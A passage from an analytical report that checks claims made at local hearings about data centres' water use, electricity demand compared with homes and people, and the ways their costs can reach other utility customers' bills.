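The Charlotte staff estimate looks low compared with what other developers have reserved. Microsoft's campus in Leesburg, Virginia, has an allocation of 1.23 million gallons a day for an estimated 126 megawatts of computing. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* suggests that evaporative cooling for 100 megawatts generally requires 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day of capacity, compared with 0.4 million in Charlotte's estimate. The top of that range must include a large safety margin, because 100 megawatts of heat could evaporate only about half that much water. The same paper mentions Arizona data centers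 with monthly water use above 9 liters per kilowatt-hour. That is hard to believe as a cooling requirement, since evaporating about 1.5 liters removes a kilowatt-hour of heat.

Whether a peak of this size is a problem depends mostly on the utility. In the most recent federal survey, from 2006, systems serving more than 500,000 people could treat an average of 9.41 million gallons a day beyond their peak demand, compared with 0.84 million for systems serving 10,001 to 50,000 people. A utility like Charlotte's could probably absorb a request for 1.2 million gallons a day, but the same request would exceed the average spare capacity of the smaller systems.

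### The claim of 5 million gallons a day

Bisnow reported in its coverage of the Charlotte hearing that large data centers can use up to 5 million gallons of water a day. It credited the Brookings Institution and named no site, year or cooling system. The number's origin is unclear. A vaguer version goes back at least to Selsky (2021), who wrote in *City OKs Google data centers amid secrecy, water worries*, an Associated Press story about The Dalles, that a single data center "can churn through millions of gallons of water per day". All of Google's data centers there together averaged just under 1 million gallons a day in 2021.

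At least one site probably does use 5 million gallons on its peak days. Google's data center in Council Bluffs, Iowa, withdrew more than a billion gallons in 2021, the most of any Google site in the country, according to Trellis. That is an average of at least 2.7 million gallons a day, so a day at 1.9 times the average would have exceeded 5 million. Sites with cooling towers typically peak at 2.0 to 2.5 times their average daily use. This is an inference from an annual total, and daily meter readings would show whether it is correct.

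Some developers have asked for more than 5 million gallons a day. One asked for about 6 million in Newton County, Georgia, where a representative of the water authority said "we just don't have the water". Planned sites in Indiana and Virginia could each receive up to 8 million. These figures are requests and allocations, and developers often ask for more than they expect to use.

"Up to 5 million" gallons a day fairly describes the largest sites on their hottest days, but not a typical site. The average Google data center consumed 450,000 gallons a day in 2021. At the highest rate ICPRB found, 8,500 gallons per megawatt per day, a site would need nearly 600 megawatts to use 5 million gallons in a day. At that rate, PowerHouse and the site in the Lysander petition, at 300 megawatts each, would use about 2.6 million gallons a day apiece. Digital Realty's campus on Moores Chapel Road would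 use 3.4 million at 400 megawatts. It could pass 5 million only if it grew to the 750 megawatts a speaker described and relied heavily on evaporative cooling.

### The unbilled water in Fayetteville, Georgia

Speakers in Charlotte also cited a data center that had used 30 million gallons without paying. Skibell (2026), in *Georgia residents seethe over 30M gallons of missing water*, had reported the case on May 7, less than three weeks before the hearing. PowerHouse would use 30 million gallons in 25 days at its estimated peak.

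QTS, a developer owned by the investment firm Blackstone, is building a 615-acre campus in Fayetteville, south of Atlanta. In a May 2025 letter, the Fayette County water system billed QTS $147,474 for more than 29 million gallons of water. According to the letter, QTS had installed one connection without the utility's knowledge, and the utility had not linked another connection to QTS's account. The speakers were right that QTS had used the water without paying, but it paid once it received the bill, long before the hearing. The utility did not fine the company.

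County officials now blame the county's own mistakes. Steve Rapson, the county administrator, told The Citizen in *Behind Fayette’s QTS Water Controversy* that staff had inspected the meter and wrongly believed a new electronic system was reading it. Vanessa Tigert, the water director who wrote the letter, told Skibell that she had not found the inspection report and "may have hit 'send' too soon".

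Accounts of how long this lasted differ by a factor of almost four. Tigert thought the bill covered about four months. Rapson said that one meter reading of roughly 15 million gallons covered six months. Ubergizmo (2026) gave 9 to 15 months, and TechRadar gave 15. Over four months, 29 million gallons averages about 240,000 gallons a day, or 1.4% of the 17.3 million the utility produces daily. Over 15 months, it averages 64,000 gallons a day, or 0.4%.

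Fayette County's *Facts about the QTS Fayetteville Data Center Campus Project* (2026) states that the utility charged QTS the construction rate of $6.46 per thousand gallons, double the normal rate. At that price, 29 million gallons would have cost about $187,000, more than the actual bill. The bill roughly fits if the utility charged the construction rate for half the water and the normal rate for the rest.

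Most of the water uses that officials and QTS list are for construction. The site has two concrete plants, truck-washing stations, and about 8,000 workers at peak periods, and crews spray water to keep down dust. But the list in The Citizen also includes filling and testing the cooling systems for the first time, so "construction, not cooling" is slightly oversimplified. Nobody has published how much water went to each use.

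The low water pressure is harder to attribute to QTS. Residents of Annelise Park, a nearby subdivision, complained about it, and the utility found the two connections when it investigated. Fayette County says the project does not affect residential pressure. Rapson said the person who complained had a problem with a private well, and the county's system has no wells. His deputy said that monitors installed after the complaints had found no problem.

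Those monitors can't show what the pressure was before they were installed. QTS's share of the county's production also can't show whether QTS lowered the pressure, because the pressure on one street depends on the flow through nearby pipes at that hour. A large draw from an industrial connection could lower it briefly even if the county had plenty of water. The case against QTS rests on timing and location, which justified an investigation but do not establish the cause.

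The county also says QTS uses less than 1% of current water production. At the construction rate, QTS's recent monthly bills of $35,000 to $38,000 correspond to 180,000 to 190,000 gallons a day, slightly more than 1% of production. Fixed charges on the bills could account for the difference.

### Closed-loop cooling

QTS says each of its finished buildings in Georgia will use about as much water as four households, because the cooling loop reuses the same water for the life of the building. Timothy Bryant, who runs the utility in Fayetteville, North Carolina, made a similar claim about new closed-loop data centers.

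Metered water use in Hillsboro partly supports Bryant. The average data center site there uses as much water as about 125 Charlotte homes, which is little for an industrial customer. A solar panel factory that once operated in Hillsboro used more in a year than all 14 data center sites combined. But the average site's use is about 30 times what QTS promises per building. Some of Hillsboro's data centers use more than one cooling method, so a few sites that use evaporative cooling may account for much of the total. The city does not list the data centers' power capacity, so their water use per megawatt cannot be compared.

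A "closed-loop" data center can still need a large water supply. Meta's 1,000-megawatt closed-loop site under construction in Lebanon, Indiana, will use no water for cooling during most of the year, but it has an agreement for up to 8 million gallons a day because it will use evaporation outdoors in the hottest weather. At the same rate per megawatt, the 225-megawatt data center that Eric Little described in Cumberland County would need an agreement for up to 1.8 million gallons a day. Little told CityView that heat exchangers would expel the heat, much as an air conditioner does. That sounds like dry cooling, but a commissioner would want written confirmation.

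The Indiana reservation is a poor guide to annual use. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* uses Meta's *2025 Environmental Data Index* (2025) to calculate that the company's US sites withdrew an average of 0.20 liters per kilowatt-hour in 2024. At that rate, the Indiana site would average no more than 1.27 million gallons a day, less than a sixth of its reservation. The gap is even wider in Microsoft's plans for a site in Wisconsin, which would average 23,000 gallons a day but reserve 700,000. That site would cool its AI servers without evaporation and use water for its other servers for at most 480 hours a year.

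Dry cooling avoids nearly all of this water use but requires more electricity. In the best comparison, between two Nevada data centers that belong to the same company, the one that mostly avoids evaporation uses 6.4–10.2% more electricity over the year for the same amount of computing. Google says water cooling cuts energy use by about 10%, according to the Free Press Journal. Industry estimates of the saving at the summer peak range from 10% to 35%, and companies seeking water allocations have a reason to prefer the higher figures. Dry cooling may add less to electricity use in Charlotte than in Nevada, because evaporation cools less effectively in humid air.

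Some places would struggle to supply enough water if their data centers didn't use dry cooling. If every data center in Loudoun Water's territory used evaporative cooling, together they would need 20 to 50 million gallons on a hot day. In 2022 the utility had less than 30 million gallons to spare.

### Water at the power plant

Brandon Jones, the Catawba Riverkeeper, argued that a 400-megawatt data center might evaporate more water through its electricity supply than through its own cooling. At the Catawba Nuclear Station's rate of roughly 13,000 gallons a day per megawatt, supplying the data center would use 5.2 million gallons a day, the figure Jones gave. The similar figure of 5 million in Bisnow's article is unrelated and refers to water used on site.

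His figure assumes that the data center draws all 400 megawatts around the clock. If it averaged 70% of that, a load chosen for illustration, the total would fall to 3.7 million gallons. A more important assumption is that all the electricity comes from Catawba or from plants that use just as much water. A utility pools the output of many plants, and nobody can trace power from one plant to one customer. Gas plants generally evaporate less water per megawatt-hour than nuclear plants, and solar panels use almost none.

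The figure of 5.2 million gallons is reasonable as a data center's share of the water used by a mostly nuclear power supply, but it is probably too high as an estimate of the data center's effect on Lake Wylie, where Catawba gets its water. Nuclear plants usually run near full output whatever the demand, so a new data center would probably not make Catawba evaporate more water. The added power would come from plants that can increase their output, or from new ones, and some of those may be in other river basins.

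Jones's broader point still holds. The highest average rate ICPRB gives for on-site water use is 1,600 gallons per megawatt per day, or 640,000 gallons a day for a 400-megawatt site. Indirect use would exceed that even if only an eighth of the site's electricity came from plants like Catawba.

National and worldwide figures also show that data centers consume more water through their electricity than on site. The Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) reports that US data centers consume 17 to 19 billion gallons a year directly, while their electricity accounted for 211 billion gallons in 2023. Worldwide, the International Energy Agency attributes about two-thirds of data centers' water consumption to electricity and a quarter to on-site cooling, according to the University of Illinois' *Data Center Expansion in Virginia*. The gap is much wider in the US figures than in the worldwide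 ones, so the size of the indirect share is far less certain than the fact that it is larger.

Power plants mostly use untreated water, so it would still be a mistake to add 5.2 million gallons to a site's direct use and compare the sum with what Charlotte's treatment plants can supply. Any comparison with homes also has to count the water used to generate the homes' electricity. By Jones's method, a house that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month accounts for about 18 gallons a day at the power plant, in addition to the 150 to 180 gallons it takes from the tap.

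Indirect water use also reduces the benefit of dry cooling. If a 300-megawatt site switched to dry cooling and needed 6.4–10.2% more electricity, as in Nevada, it would draw another 19 to 31 megawatts. Generating that power at plants like Catawba would use 250,000 to 400,000 gallons of water a day. At ICPRB's highest rate, the switch would save at most about 480,000 gallons a day on site, averaged over the year. Charlotte's water system would keep the full savings, but the extra water drawn from rivers for the power plants could offset more than half of them.

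## Whether 300 megawatts could supply 750,000 people

How much water a data center evaporates depends on how much electricity it draws. In the best-known description of that draw from the May hearings, a resident told the Charlotte City Council on May 26 that a 300-megawatt data center, probably PowerHouse, would use enough energy to power a city of 750,000 people. WSOC TV, which reported the remark, gave no source for the number. Developers have also proposed 300-megawatt sites in Lysander, New York, and Fayetteville, North Carolina, but the comparison comes from the Charlotte hearing.

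His figure of 750,000 people is too high for North Carolina. A site that drew 300 megawatts all year would use about as much electricity as 477,000 North Carolinians use at home. Counting the electricity used by shops, offices and factories as well lowers that figure to about 212,000 people. In New York, where people use less than half as much electricity at home, the same site would match the home use of more than a million people.

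### Home use and all use

Dividing 300 megawatts among 750,000 people gives each of them 400 watts, or about 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year.

The average American residential customer used 863 kilowatt-hours a month in 2024, according to EIA's *2024 Average Monthly Bill*, a table based on surveys by the federal Energy Information Administration. The average was 1,015 in North Carolina and 571 in New York. A "customer" here is an account, which usually means one home. Multiplying the average by the number of customers gives total home use, and dividing that by the population gives home use per person, with no need to guess how many people live in a household. (The same data imply 2.4 residents per account nationwide, 2.2 in North Carolina and 2.7 in New York.)

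The United States had 341.8 million residents in July 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau (2026). Its *Estimates of the Total Resident Population and Resident Population Age 18 Years* gives 11.2 million for North Carolina and 20.0 million for New York. These counts are a year newer than the figures for home electricity use, but that difference should change the results by only about 1%.

Total electricity use is much larger than home use. Americans used 4.20 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, of which homes bought 1.51 trillion, according to EIA's *Use of electricity*. EIA's *North Carolina Electricity Profile 2024* (2025) lists 136.9 million megawatt-hours of sales in the state, plus 1.6 million that businesses generated for their own use. EIA's *New York Electricity Profile 2024* (2025) lists similar totals, with 140.5 million in sales and 2.7 million generated by businesses for their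 own use, for nearly twice as many people.

A 300-megawatt site running at full load all year would use 2.628 million megawatt-hours. The table shows that total divided by each measure of electricity use per person.

| | United States | North Carolina | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home use per person (kWh a year) | 4,340 | 5,510 | 2,540 |
| People 300 MW would supply, home use only | 606,000 | 477,000 | 1,034,000 |
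| All electricity use per person (kWh a year) | 12,290 | 12,370 | 7,160 |
| People 300 MW would supply, all uses | 214,000 | 212,000 | 367,000 |

The highest answer is almost five times the lowest, although the data center is the same in every column. Counting all electricity use instead of only home use changes the answer by a factor of 2.2 in North Carolina and 2.8 in New York.

Heating and air conditioning are the largest uses of electricity in American homes, and they probably explain much of the difference between the two states. North Carolina has longer, hotter summers, and more of its homes heat with electricity. Power is also cheaper there, at 14 cents a kilowatt-hour for homes in 2024, compared with 24 cents in New York.

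The resident spoke of a city, so counting only household electricity would overstate how many people 300 megawatts could supply. Because many cities have little heavy industry, including factories may give too low a number. National sales to residential and commercial customers, excluding factories, come to about 8,780 kilowatt-hours per person a year. At that rate, 300 megawatts would supply about 300,000 people. This estimate is slightly low because commercial sales include existing data centers.

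He almost certainly meant electricity, although he said "energy", according to WSOC TV's account. A city gets much of its energy from gasoline and natural gas, so counting those fuels would make the number of people 300 megawatts could supply far smaller.

### Where the number may have come from

Eighteen days before the hearing, Axios told Charlotte readers that one gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, could power about 750,000 homes. The resident also cited 750,000, but he was counting people instead of homes, and 300 megawatts is less than a third of the power. He may have remembered the number but not the units. At the ratio Axios used, 300 megawatts would power 225,000 homes, which would need an average of 3.3 residents each to house 750,000 people.

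The resident may instead have used a common rule of thumb that one megawatt supplies 1,000 homes. By that rule, 300 megawatts supplies 300,000 homes, or exactly 750,000 people at 2.5 people per home. The rule assumes that a home uses 730 kilowatt-hours a month, which is too low for North Carolina but too high for New York. Both explanations are guesses, and the coverage of the hearing doesn't connect the resident to either.

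His number roughly fits a larger version of the project. If PowerHouse grew to 500 megawatts, the top of the City of Charlotte's range, and ran at full load all year, it would use as much electricity as 795,000 North Carolinians use at home. If all uses of electricity are counted, not just home use, it would match the consumption of 354,000 people.

### Other comparisons with homes

People at other hearings and in other states have used different numbers of homes to describe the same amount of power. The table scales each comparison to 300 megawatts and shows the electricity use per home that it implies.

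| Comparison | Implied use per home or customer (kWh a month) | Equivalent for 300 MW | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 MW, 200,000 homes | 1,095 | 200,000 homes | Citizens Against Lysander Data Center |
| 100 MW, more than 75,000 homes | Less than 973 | More than 225,000 homes | Tompkins Weekly |
| 1,000 MW, 750,000 homes | 973 | 225,000 homes | Axios |
| 100 MW, 80,000 households | 913 | 240,000 households | South Dakota Legislative Research Council |
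| 228 MW, 86,500 customers of all kinds | 1,924 | 114,000 customers | CityView |
| North Carolina average home | 1,015 | 216,000 homes | EIA |
| New York average home | 571 | 384,000 homes | EIA |
| United States average home | 863 | 254,000 homes | EIA |

The four comparisons with homes are closer than they look. Three would be reasonable for North Carolina or the country as a whole, and the fourth, from Lysander, is somewhat low. None fits New York well, although two come from debates there.

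The Lysander petition assumed that a home uses about as much electricity as the average Texas home, which uses 1,096 kilowatt-hours a month. At the average usage of New York homes, 300 megawatts would supply 384,000 homes. The petition therefore understated the number of homes by nearly half, even though its organizers wanted to show how large the project was.

The petition also says that 300 megawatts is nearly as much as the first phase of Micron's planned chip factory in nearby Clay needs. This comparison may be more useful to grid planners, because the data center and the factory are both single customers asking for a large supply at one place. It also doesn't depend on how much power a typical home uses.

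The figure of 75,000 homes comes from Lansing, New York, where residents were debating a data center that the company Terawulf proposed on Cayuga Lake. Tompkins Weekly's *Lansing debates year-long construction moratorium amid controversy over proposed AI data center* credits it to a Bloomberg report. In New York, 100 megawatts would supply about 128,000 homes, so "more than" 75,000 is technically correct but understates the number by about 53,000.

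The South Dakota Legislative Research Council wrote that 80,000 American households need about 100 megawatts. Federal data give about 85,000 households per 100 megawatts for the country and 73,000 for South Dakota, so 80,000 is a good round number for the state's legislators.

Fayetteville's figure differs because it counts all of the city utility's customers, including stores, hospitals and factories. At their average use, 300 megawatts would supply about 114,000 customers, roughly half the number of North Carolina homes it would supply. If all 86,500 customers were average North Carolina homes, they would draw only 120 megawatts, so at least 108 of the 228 megawatts must go to something other than ordinary household use.

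This comparison is useful to a Fayetteville official who wants to know how a new customer would affect the local utility. But repeating the number as "114,000 homes" would be incorrect.

The speaker who compared Digital Realty's Moores Chapel campus with Mooresville was more careful in one way, because he specified residential demand. Bisnow quoted his range as "eight to 14 times", and both ends give nearly the same figure for the town. The campus's first 400 megawatts divided by eight is 50 megawatts, and its eventual 750 divided by 14 is about 54.

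Mooresville had about 50,000 residents in the 2020 census. At the state's average rate of home use, they would draw about 32 megawatts, not 50. The speaker may have used the town's peak demand, which would be fair to compare with a data center's maximum. Compared with average home use, 750 megawatts would be about 24 times the town's draw, so his claim, if anything, understated the ratio. The 750-megawatt figure is less reliable, since the city lists the campus at 400.

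A much lower comparison, of unclear origin, has circulated about a North Carolina campus with about 80 backup generators of 3 megawatts each. The campus would supposedly use only as much power as 10,000 homes, which is hard to reconcile with the number of generators. Ten thousand average North Carolina homes draw about 14 megawatts, while the generators could produce 240. Operators install spare generators in case some fail to start, but even if half of these were spares, the other half could supply 86,000 homes. The 10,000 figure might describe an early phase of the campus, or it might be missing a zero. One hundred thousand homes would draw 139 megawatts, a believable load for a site with that much backup.

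The same method works for all four projects on Charlotte's list. The table assumes each runs at full load all year, which none of them will do.

| Project | Capacity | North Carolina homes | People, home use only | People, all uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Tower, Hood Road | 3 MW | 2,200 | 4,800 | 2,100 |
| Digital Realty, city center | 12 MW | 8,600 | 19,000 | 8,500 |
| PowerHouse, low estimate | 300 MW | 216,000 | 477,000 | 212,000 |
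| PowerHouse, high estimate | 500 MW | 360,000 | 795,000 | 354,000 |
| Digital Realty, Moores Chapel | 400 MW | 288,000 | 636,000 | 283,000 |

American Tower's 3 megawatts could supply about 2,200 homes. That is a lot of power for a 40,000-square-foot building but little for a grid that serves more than 5 million homes statewide. At 700 megawatts, PowerHouse and Moores Chapel together would use the equivalent of about 4.5% of the electricity that all North Carolina customers bought in 2024.

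### Comparing a maximum with an average

All these comparisons with homes divide the data center's maximum draw by the average draw of a home. Homes draw much more than their average on a cold morning or a hot afternoon, and utilities have to build enough power plants for those hours.

A like-for-like comparison could use a state's generating capacity per resident. Power plants in North Carolina could produce 36,337 megawatts in summer 2024, according to EIA. That is about 3.2 kilowatts per person, more than twice the average use per person when shops and factories are included. By this measure, 300 megawatts corresponds to only about 92,000 people.

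This comparison is rough because the state's capacity includes solar farms that produce nothing on a dark winter morning and plants that stand by in case others fail. Utilities in North Carolina can also import power. Still, the comparison shows that a data center could represent a much smaller share of the state's generating capacity than of its electricity sales. A planner deciding how many plants to build has good reason to compare maximums, while someone estimating fuel use or emissions needs the averages.

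To compare averages, it is necessary to know how much of its stated capacity a data center draws over a year.

### Load below the stated capacity

A data center's stated capacity has to cover the hour of highest demand the developer can foresee, when the servers are busy and hot weather increases the need for cooling. Developers also leave room for growth, and tenants often reserve more power than their computers use at first. A site's actual peak may therefore stay below its stated capacity, and its average use is lower than its peak.

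The gap between a site's stated capacity and its peak use is easy to confuse with the gap between its peak and average use. Suppose a 300-megawatt site peaks at 200 megawatts and averages 160. Its load factor, which is average use divided by peak use, is 80%, but on average it uses only 53% of its stated capacity. Someone who multiplied 300 megawatts by the load factor would get 240 megawatts, 50% more than the site's actual average.

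How steadily a data center draws power also depends on the kind of computing it does. Training a large AI model can keep thousands of chips busy day and night for weeks, while servers that answer users' requests are busier at some hours than at others. PowerHouse's developer has not finished a building, so there is no record of what its future tenants will run or how steady their load will be.

However, the whole site could draw more than 300 megawatts if PowerHouse's figure for "critical power" covers only the computers. If cooling and other equipment added 20%, for example, the site's maximum would be 360 megawatts, and it could average 300 megawatts by running at 83% of that maximum.

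Without a measured load, the claim can still be checked against how much electricity 750,000 people use. In New York, their home use averages about 218 megawatts, so a 300-megawatt site would have to run at about 73% of capacity on average for the claim to hold. In North Carolina, their home use averages 472 megawatts, more than the site could draw. When all electricity uses are counted, the claim fails in both states even if the site always runs at full capacity.

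The next table shows what happens at lower loads. The percentages are illustrative, and they are shares of stated capacity, not load factors.

| Average load of a 300 MW site | North Carolina, home use | North Carolina, all uses | United States, home use | New York, home use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 MW (100%) | 477,000 | 212,000 | 606,000 | 1,034,000 |
| 240 MW (80%) | 381,000 | 170,000 | 485,000 | 827,000 |
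| 210 MW (70%) | 334,000 | 149,000 | 424,000 | 724,000 |
| 150 MW (50%) | 238,000 | 106,000 | 303,000 | 517,000 |

A 300-megawatt site in Charlotte running at half its stated capacity would use as much electricity as about 106,000 people use for all purposes. That is about a seventh of the 750,000 people the resident cited.

The Lysander petition's comparison to 200,000 homes would also be right if the 300-megawatt site averaged 52% of its capacity. That many New York homes draw about 156 megawatts on average. The organizers probably didn't have this in mind, since they wrote that a "300 MW draw" could power that many homes, but their number is a reasonable guess at what the site might use over a year.

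### Years of growth

A new campus takes years to reach even its normal load. PowerHouse's first building, due in spring 2027, would have only about 60 of the campus's 300 megawatts. At full load, the building would match the home electricity use of 95,000 North Carolinians, or the total use of about 42,000. It will probably draw less in its first months, while tenants install their servers.

Eric Little described a similar plan for his client's 225-megawatt data center in Cumberland County, to be built in two stages of a million square feet each. He expected construction to take 15 to 18 months. If each stage used half the power, the first would need about 112 megawatts, and the comparison with the local utility's entire load would apply only once the second stage was full.

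Connecting to the grid can also delay a project. One that needs only a new substation, which connects it to high-voltage lines, must wait two to three years for engineering, parts and construction, according to REBIC's *Data Centers in the Charlotte Region* (2026), an industry guide. New transmission lines can take much longer. Generators and backup batteries take at least 42 weeks to arrive, and gas turbines have a five-year backlog.

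Duke Energy, which supplies most of the Charlotte area, seems to expect data centers to use less power than their full capacity. It was tracking 7.6 gigawatts of data centers in May, with 5 gigawatts under construction, Axios reported. Duke also said that data centers could make up about 10% of its electricity sales by 2030. If the 5 gigawatts ran at full load, they would use 43.8 million megawatt-hours a year. For that to be 10% of sales, Duke would have to sell 438 million megawatt-hours, more than three times what all of North Carolina's customers bought in 2024 and far more than Duke sells.

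So Duke's forecast makes sense only if the data centers average much less than 5 gigawatts in 2030. If Duke sold twice as much electricity as North Carolina uses (again an illustrative figure), 10% of its sales would average 3.1 gigawatts, or about 63% of the capacity under construction. The average could be that low because of a low load factor or slow growth, or because some sites may not open by 2030, and this calculation can't distinguish between these causes. Duke's forecast could also turn out to be too high or too low.

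Duke says data centers currently account for less than 1% of its peak demand. PowerHouse's 300 megawatts would equal about 0.8% of North Carolina's generating capacity, so the campus might eventually draw nearly as much power as all the data centers Duke already serves. The comparison is rough because Duke also operates in other states.

### Requests that may never become load

Many proposed data centers will never draw any power. Duke received more than 300 inquiries from prospective large customers in 2025, and 48 projects, fewer than one in six, moved forward, according to REBIC. Some of those projects may not open either.

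The 48 were not all data centers. REBIC says they represented 40,000 jobs in North Carolina, an average of more than 800 each. That would be very unusual for data centers and suggests that many were factories. The ratio is therefore some evidence about large customers in general, but it can't show what share of data center inquiries are serious.

Texas has an even larger gap between requests and plausible demand. Pablo Vegas, who runs the state's grid operator, ERCOT, told lawmakers that incoming businesses planned to draw another 410,000 megawatts over the next few years, according to Texas Standard's *Texas lawmakers held a hearing on data centers*. The United States averaged about 479,000 megawatts in 2025. If all the requested Texas projects were real, they would use 86% as much electricity as that at full load and 43% as much at half load. The equipment backlogs alone make growth on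 that scale impossible within a few years.

Developers have reasons to request more power than they will use. An early request can hold a place in line, and a company choosing between several locations may send a request to a utility in each one for the same project. Adding up the requests then counts one data center several times.

Duke has tried to discourage speculative projects with a nonrefundable $100,000 study fee, but that is a small price for keeping open the option of a project worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Duke may also ask customers for a refundable deposit equal to the estimated cost of the infrastructure they need, which gives developers a stronger reason to request only the power they expect to use.

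Cumberland County has a smaller version of the problem. Three proposals became public there within about nine months. Little's is 225 megawatts. Energy Storage Solutions, of Rocky Mount, planned a 300-megawatt site on Dunn Road, but a local economic development official now says it will not go ahead. The third, from Terra Nexus Ventures, is 300 megawatts in one version of CityView's story and 200 in another (CityView, 2026).

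The three proposals totaled 725 or 825 megawatts, depending on which number is right for Terra Nexus. Either total is more than three times the local utility's average load. Without Dunn Road, the total is 425 or 525 megawatts. A resident who added up the announcements in the fall would have been using reasonable public numbers, but the sum would have included at least 300 megawatts that never existed.

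The Lysander project is also at the request stage. Ranalli Super DC, the local developer, applied in May 2025 to connect its 300 megawatts to the state grid, according to CNY Signal. At full load, the site would use nearly 2% as much electricity in a year as New York's customers bought in 2024. The application is evidence that the developer wants the option to build at that size, but not that it has tenants for 300 megawatts of computing. Utilities can't simply ignore such requests, because power lines and plants take years to build, but if a utility builds for customers who never arrive, other customers may have to cover the cost.

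## How a data center's costs reach other customers' bills

A data center pays its own electric bill. Other customers' bills go up if the utility spends more to serve the data center than the data center pays, or if the data center's demand raises a market price that everyone pays. Their bills can go down if the data center pays more than it costs to serve.

How a data center's costs reach other customers' bills depends partly on how electricity prices are set, which varies among the towns that debated moratoriums in May. Duke Energy, which supplies Charlotte, owns both power plants and wires. In a rate case, it asks the North Carolina Utilities Commission to let it collect enough each year to cover its costs and earn a return on its investments. The commission decides how much is justified and divides that amount among households, businesses and factories.

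According to the NAACP (2026), which had campaigned for the moratorium, Baltimore passed a one-year pause on May 13 after a surge in bills from the local utility, BGE. BGE's customers depend on a regional power market run by PJM, which manages the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. Auctions, rather than a state commission, set prices in that market.

The Public Works Commission (PWC), the city-owned utility in Fayetteville, North Carolina, has no shareholders, so any gain or loss from a new data center goes to the city and the utility's customers.

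### New power plants

A utility needs enough power plants for the hour of highest demand, plus a reserve in case some fail. Duke is planning for a 22% reserve by 2031, so a data center that drew 300 megawatts in that hour would require 366 megawatts of capacity.

On November 16, the North Carolina Utilities Commission (2026) gave Duke approval to pursue about 3,840 megawatts of new gas plants between 2030 and 2033, along with up to 2,300 megawatts of solar and 2,700 of batteries. It also let Duke keep some coal units open longer and spend up to $440 million developing nuclear plants. In its announcement, the commission cited growing demand in general and did not say how much of that demand comes from data centers.

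New plants raise other customers' bills when they cost more than the old ones and everyone pays the same rate. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on plants that serve 10,000 megawatts of peak demand, or $100 per kilowatt. A 1,000-megawatt data center then arrives, and any new capacity costs $200 per kilowatt a year. (All of these numbers are invented, and the example leaves out fuel and reserves.)

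| What happens | Yearly cost of plants | Demand that pays for them | Cost per kilowatt | Change for existing customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | $1.0 billion | 10,000 MW | $100 | — |
| The data center uses spare capacity | $1.0 billion | 11,000 MW | $91 | −9% |
| The utility builds a plant for it | $1.2 billion | 11,000 MW | $109 | +9% |
| The utility builds a plant, and the data center leaves | $1.2 billion | 10,000 MW | $120 | +20% |
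| The utility builds a plant, and the data center shuts down but pays for 75% of its demand | $1.2 billion | 10,750 MW | $112 | +12% |

The same data center can lower existing customers' bills by 9% or raise them by 20%. If new capacity cost the same as the old, $100 per kilowatt, their bills would not change. A minimum payment reduces the harm to them when the data center shuts down, but it doesn't prevent the 9% increase that comes from charging an average rate for an expensive new plant. To prevent that increase, the utility would have to charge the data center more than the average rate.

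Duke's rates will rise in January, but the increase is poor evidence of how data centers affect other customers' bills. Duke estimates that a household served by its Charlotte-area utility and using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month will pay $6.53 more a month in 2027 and another $4.66 in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *North Carolina Approves Duke Rate Hikes, Revises Data Center Tariff* (2026). EconoTimes does not break the increase down by cause. The gas plants approved in November won't run before 2030, so they can account for little of the increase.

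The 3.7% figure is also easy to misread as a two-year total. *Duke Energy rates are going up next year* (Turner, 2026) gives it as the average increase for households "over the next two years". EconoTimes describes it as an annual average, which fits the dollar amounts better. They total $11.19, or about 8% of a $140 bill, which is what 1,000 kilowatt-hours cost at the state's average price in 2024.

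### New transmission lines

The line that connects a data center to the grid usually serves nobody else, so a utility can bill the data center for it. The cost of upgrades elsewhere on the network is harder to assign. A data center may require a new transformer 30 miles away, but that transformer also carries other customers' power, and utilities commonly spread its cost among all their customers.

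Other customers pay more if the data center's share of these charges is less than the cost of the upgrades it requires. They pay less if the existing lines have room, because the data center then shares the cost of lines they would have paid for anyway. An upgrade can also be only partly due to the data center, for example if it replaces an old line that the utility would have had to rebuild in ten years.

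Duke must collect contributions from large data centers for facilities built specifically for them. It must also collect letters of credit from them for transmission upgrades. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay if the customer doesn't, so it protects against default but doesn't determine how much the customer owes. The state commission has not yet decided who will pay some of the transmission costs.

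In October, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, approved separate rules for large customers on Duke's lines. Commissioner David Rosner called them "meaningful, if imperfect, new protections" and said consumer protections were inadequate across the country, according to *FERC approves Duke large load transmission rules despite cost-shift concerns* (Howland, 2026).

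### Wholesale and capacity prices

In PJM, a data center can raise the bills of people who live several states away. Utilities and other suppliers there buy energy by the megawatt-hour and also pay generators a capacity price for being available at peak demand. If a data center's demand raises either price, everyone who buys at that price pays more, not just the data center.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a market buys 100,000 megawatts of capacity at $100 per megawatt per day, and a new 1,000-megawatt data center raises the price to $102. The data center pays $102,000 a day. The other customers pay an extra $2 on each of their 100,000 megawatts, or $200,000 a day, which is almost twice the data center's own bill. A developer who says "we pay our own way" and a resident who says "you raised my bill" can therefore both be right.

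Energy prices work similarly. The market generally runs the cheapest plants first, and the most expensive one it needs sets the price for that hour. Prices fall when new plants arrive faster than new demand. Growing demand raises bills less for Duke's customers in Charlotte. Duke also has to run more expensive plants, but its customers pay what the fuel cost, not the price of the costliest plant on every megawatt-hour.

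A data center that cuts its power use during the few hours of highest demand would need much less new capacity. PJM is working on rules that would let large customers connect if they agree to do this when necessary.

#### From the auction to a monthly bill

PJM charges for capacity according to how much power customers draw when system-wide demand peaks. A household's monthly cost is roughly its share of that peak, in megawatts, multiplied by the auction price and by 30 days. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) puts the regional price at $329.17 per megawatt-day for the year that began in June 2026.

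At $329.17 per megawatt per day, the cost for a household that draws 3 kilowatts at the peak is 99 cents a day, or $29.63 a month. The 3 kilowatts is an assumption, about two and a half times what an average American home draws over the year. Each kilowatt more or less changes the monthly cost by $9.88.

| Year, starting in June | Regional price per megawatt-day | Monthly cost for a household at 3 kW |
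|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.60 |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $24.29 |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $29.63 |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $30.01 |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $29.25 |
| 2028, in PJM's simulation without a price cap | $554.72 | $49.92 |

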